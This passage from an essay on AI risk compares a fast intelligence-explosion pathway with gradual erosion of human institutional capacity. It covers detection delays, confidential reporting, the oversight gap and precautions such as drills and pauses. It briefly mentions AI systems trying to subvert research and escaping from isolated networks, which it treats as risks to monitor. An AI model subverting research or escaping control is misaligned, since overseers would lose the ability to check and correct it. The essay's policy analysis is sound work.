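The observation that mattered most in the example takes about two years to make. If chip output doubles in 9 months and each later doubling takes a quarter less time, the next three take about 6.8, 5.1 and 3.8 months. Confirming three cuts in doubling time therefore takes four doublings, or almost 25 months, by which time chip output has grown 16-fold. In the calculation from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, software progress would have become ten times as fast eight months before then.

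Watching software progress would be quicker, but people may still recognise the signs late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models that existed on 15 July 2026. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had unusually good access to the company's data, yet it published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date. If progress was twice as fast as before, those months brought nearly eight months of progress at the old rate.

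Lower thresholds would give earlier warnings but more false alarms. A government ready to halt AI research after a single acceleration would have done so in 2024, when the cause was probably a new training method. A single acceleration could instead trigger an inspection, which would do little harm if unnecessary, and only repeated accelerations would trigger a halt.

Signs of gradual erosion can also come late because people who learned the work before AI are still there to do it. A ministry that stopped hiring junior staff in 2026 might pass every drill until 2036, then could start failing within a few years as its experienced staff retired. Counting the people in training would have revealed the problem a decade earlier. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the number and seniority of researchers at AI companies, and the same count would be useful in courts, hospitals and tax offices.

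The share of government revenue that comes from AI companies has a similar problem as a warning sign. A government that gets 30% of its income from them may have lost some of its reason to care about the warning. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use, argues that legislatures should pass such taxes before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. A lower threshold, perhaps 15%, would be a more useful prompt to act, though weaker evidence that erosion was under way.

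There is also no agreed point at which an explosion starts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* leaves an exact definition to future work. Looking at the same figures, one government might declare an emergency while another waited for another quarter's data.

### How secrecy and prosperity hide the signs

The most useful evidence about the fast pathway is inside a few companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. The November assessment of Anthropic illustrates the problem. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including the internal models brings the estimated speed-up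 to about 1.9 times.

Even with internal data, the estimated speedup depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. A 1.1 times speedup would be negligible, while at 2.9 a year of progress would take about four months.

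Secrecy can also make an explosion look closer than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that much of the evidence comes from researchers whose employers have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. It suggests having companies share internal productivity data with regulators or independent evaluators, possibly through a trusted consortium.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive measures, such as how companies divide their compute and how often AI systems try to subvert research. Companies might accept this more readily if governments published only industry-wide figures. But an industry average can obscure a sharp acceleration at one company. If four developers are progressing at their usual pace and a fifth at three times its usual pace, the average speed-up is only 1.4 times. Regulators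 would therefore need to see each company's figures, even if the public did not.

People can miss gradual erosion even when nobody hides it. Incomes may be rising, services may be getting faster, and, as Moon and Boudreaux put it, no single change appears catastrophic. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about armed forces, where small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people had given up their authority. It suggests following the same institutions over many years, which can reveal a trend that is not visible in any individual step.

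Cultural change may be even harder to judge. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise economic and political disempowerment, but that cultural disempowerment is hidden from them because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. If AI-made entertainment and advice gradually led people to care less about making their own decisions, they might still report in surveys that they were satisfied.

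Treating contentment as a sign of hidden erosion could make the gradual hypothesis impossible to refute. Citizens are likely to be content if AI has reshaped what they want, but also if it has simply made life better. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so contentment is little evidence of either hidden erosion or safety. Better tests, such as delegation drills and checks on whether officials notice errors planted on purpose, would not depend on how people feel.

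### How the pathways can combine

Erosion could leave institutions too weak to respond to an explosion. Suppose a government has replaced most of its technical staff with AI systems from the leading company. When that company reports that its new model is safe, nobody in the government can check the claim without asking another of the company's models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that automating important state functions could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people.

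The same process could happen inside the company. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. As AI does more of the work, it produces more code and experiments for people to check, and faster progress makes each decision more consequential. Meanwhile, the company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. The company could gradually lose its human checks and then have an intelligence explosion that nobody there could supervise.

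An explosion could also overwhelm institutions that were working well when it began. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with a scenario in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day.

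The danger comes from technology speeding up while people and institutional timetables do not. If everything sped up equally, history would be the same but faster. Forethought compares this mismatch with a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments and courts would still operate, but their decisions would often concern technology that had already been replaced. Ord also points out that larger jumps between models would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.

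The two pathways would be hardest to tell apart if dependence on AI built up in a few years rather than the decades it might have taken. Suppose AI research accelerates, and a much better system becomes available every few months. Hospitals, armies and finance ministries adopt each one because their rivals do. After three years, nobody can run these institutions without AI, although no AI system has seized anything. Chip output would have accelerated, as the fast hypothesis predicts, and attempts to take work back from AI would fail, as the gradual one predicts.

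Someone who considered only two hypotheses would misread this evidence. Suppose the doubling time of chip output is cut three times, with the same probabilities as before, and most delegation drills also fail. If the drills' failure has a probability of 0.1 on the fast hypothesis and 0.8 on the gradual one, the likelihood ratios of fast to gradual are 8 for the cuts and ⅛ for the failed drills. These cancel out, so the odds between fast and gradual return to where they started, and it seems that nothing has been learned. Adding a combined hypothesis that makes both observations likely changes the result.

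| | Fast only | Gradual only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Chance of three cuts | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Chance that most drills fail | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability after both observations | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |

The order of events would then help show how the pathways had combined. If drills were already failing before AI progress sped up, erosion came first and may have weakened the response to the explosion. If the failures followed a burst of progress, the explosion probably caused the dependence. Governments can establish this order only if they start measuring before either pathway has gone far.

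### What the distinction means for precautions

Several precautions would help on both pathways. Regular reports from AI companies could reveal an explosion, and could also reveal erosion if they covered which decisions the companies had handed to AI. Keeping people who can do important work without AI would make delegation reversible and give a government people to rely on if it had to switch off a dangerous system quickly. Independent auditors and courts able to overrule both companies and ministries would also help.

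*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, and would come too late if governments waited for the capabilities to arrive. Governments therefore have reason to start building these safeguards before they know which pathway they are on.

Limits on the pace of AI research mainly address the fast pathway. Ord mentions speed limits on how much capabilities may rise in a month, and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. These would give institutions time to adapt, but would not stop firms and ministries from becoming dependent on models they already had. A rule that a person must review every benefit refusal would protect claimants from gradual erosion, but would not slow an intelligence explosion.

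Beliefs about the pathways can also affect whether people support limits. Someone who expects decades of slow change after dangerous AI appears may see little need to restrict research now, because they expect to have time to correct mistakes. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years of the first dangerous systems will think most of those corrections have to happen beforehand.

The clearest conflict is over governments' own use of AI. Forethought recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles to advanced AI in government and building AI tools that improve collective decisions, so that officials can keep up with an intelligence explosion. On the gradual pathway, the same policy could speed up the loss of skills and independent judgement. A government could reduce the conflict by using AI for advice, buying from several suppliers and running regular drills without AI. Some conflict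 would remain, because officials who needed AI to keep up could not stop using it during the explosion.

An explosion is easier to stop if a few well-guarded data centres hold most of the chips, because inspectors have fewer places to watch, but whoever controls those data centres would have enormous power. Forethought would prefer to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keep leading AI available to many parties. That protects against concentrated power, but enforcing a pause would then require more governments to agree.

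Emergency powers carry a similar risk. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that governments develop ways to pause specific AI research in data centres, but warns that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except its favourite. It also suggests running some automated research on isolated networks to prevent AI systems from escaping or being stolen. Isolation would make the research harder for outsiders to see, unless inspectors had access to the network.

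Taxing AI to replace lost wages can work against its own purpose, because it would also raise the share of state revenue that comes from AI, and the gradual account warns about that dependence. A hard-to-repeal law that paid some of the money directly to citizens would leave governments less to spend as they liked, but it would not make them need their citizens' work again.

When precautions against the two pathways conflict, the choice depends on how likely each pathway is and how easily a government could undo a mistake. At 7 to 1 in favour of a fast explosion, gradual erosion would still have a one in eight chance. A government at those odds might reasonably adopt AI advisers quickly while keeping enough trained staff to be able to dismiss the advisers later. Training those staff would cost little compared with what the government would lose if it needed them and no longer had them.
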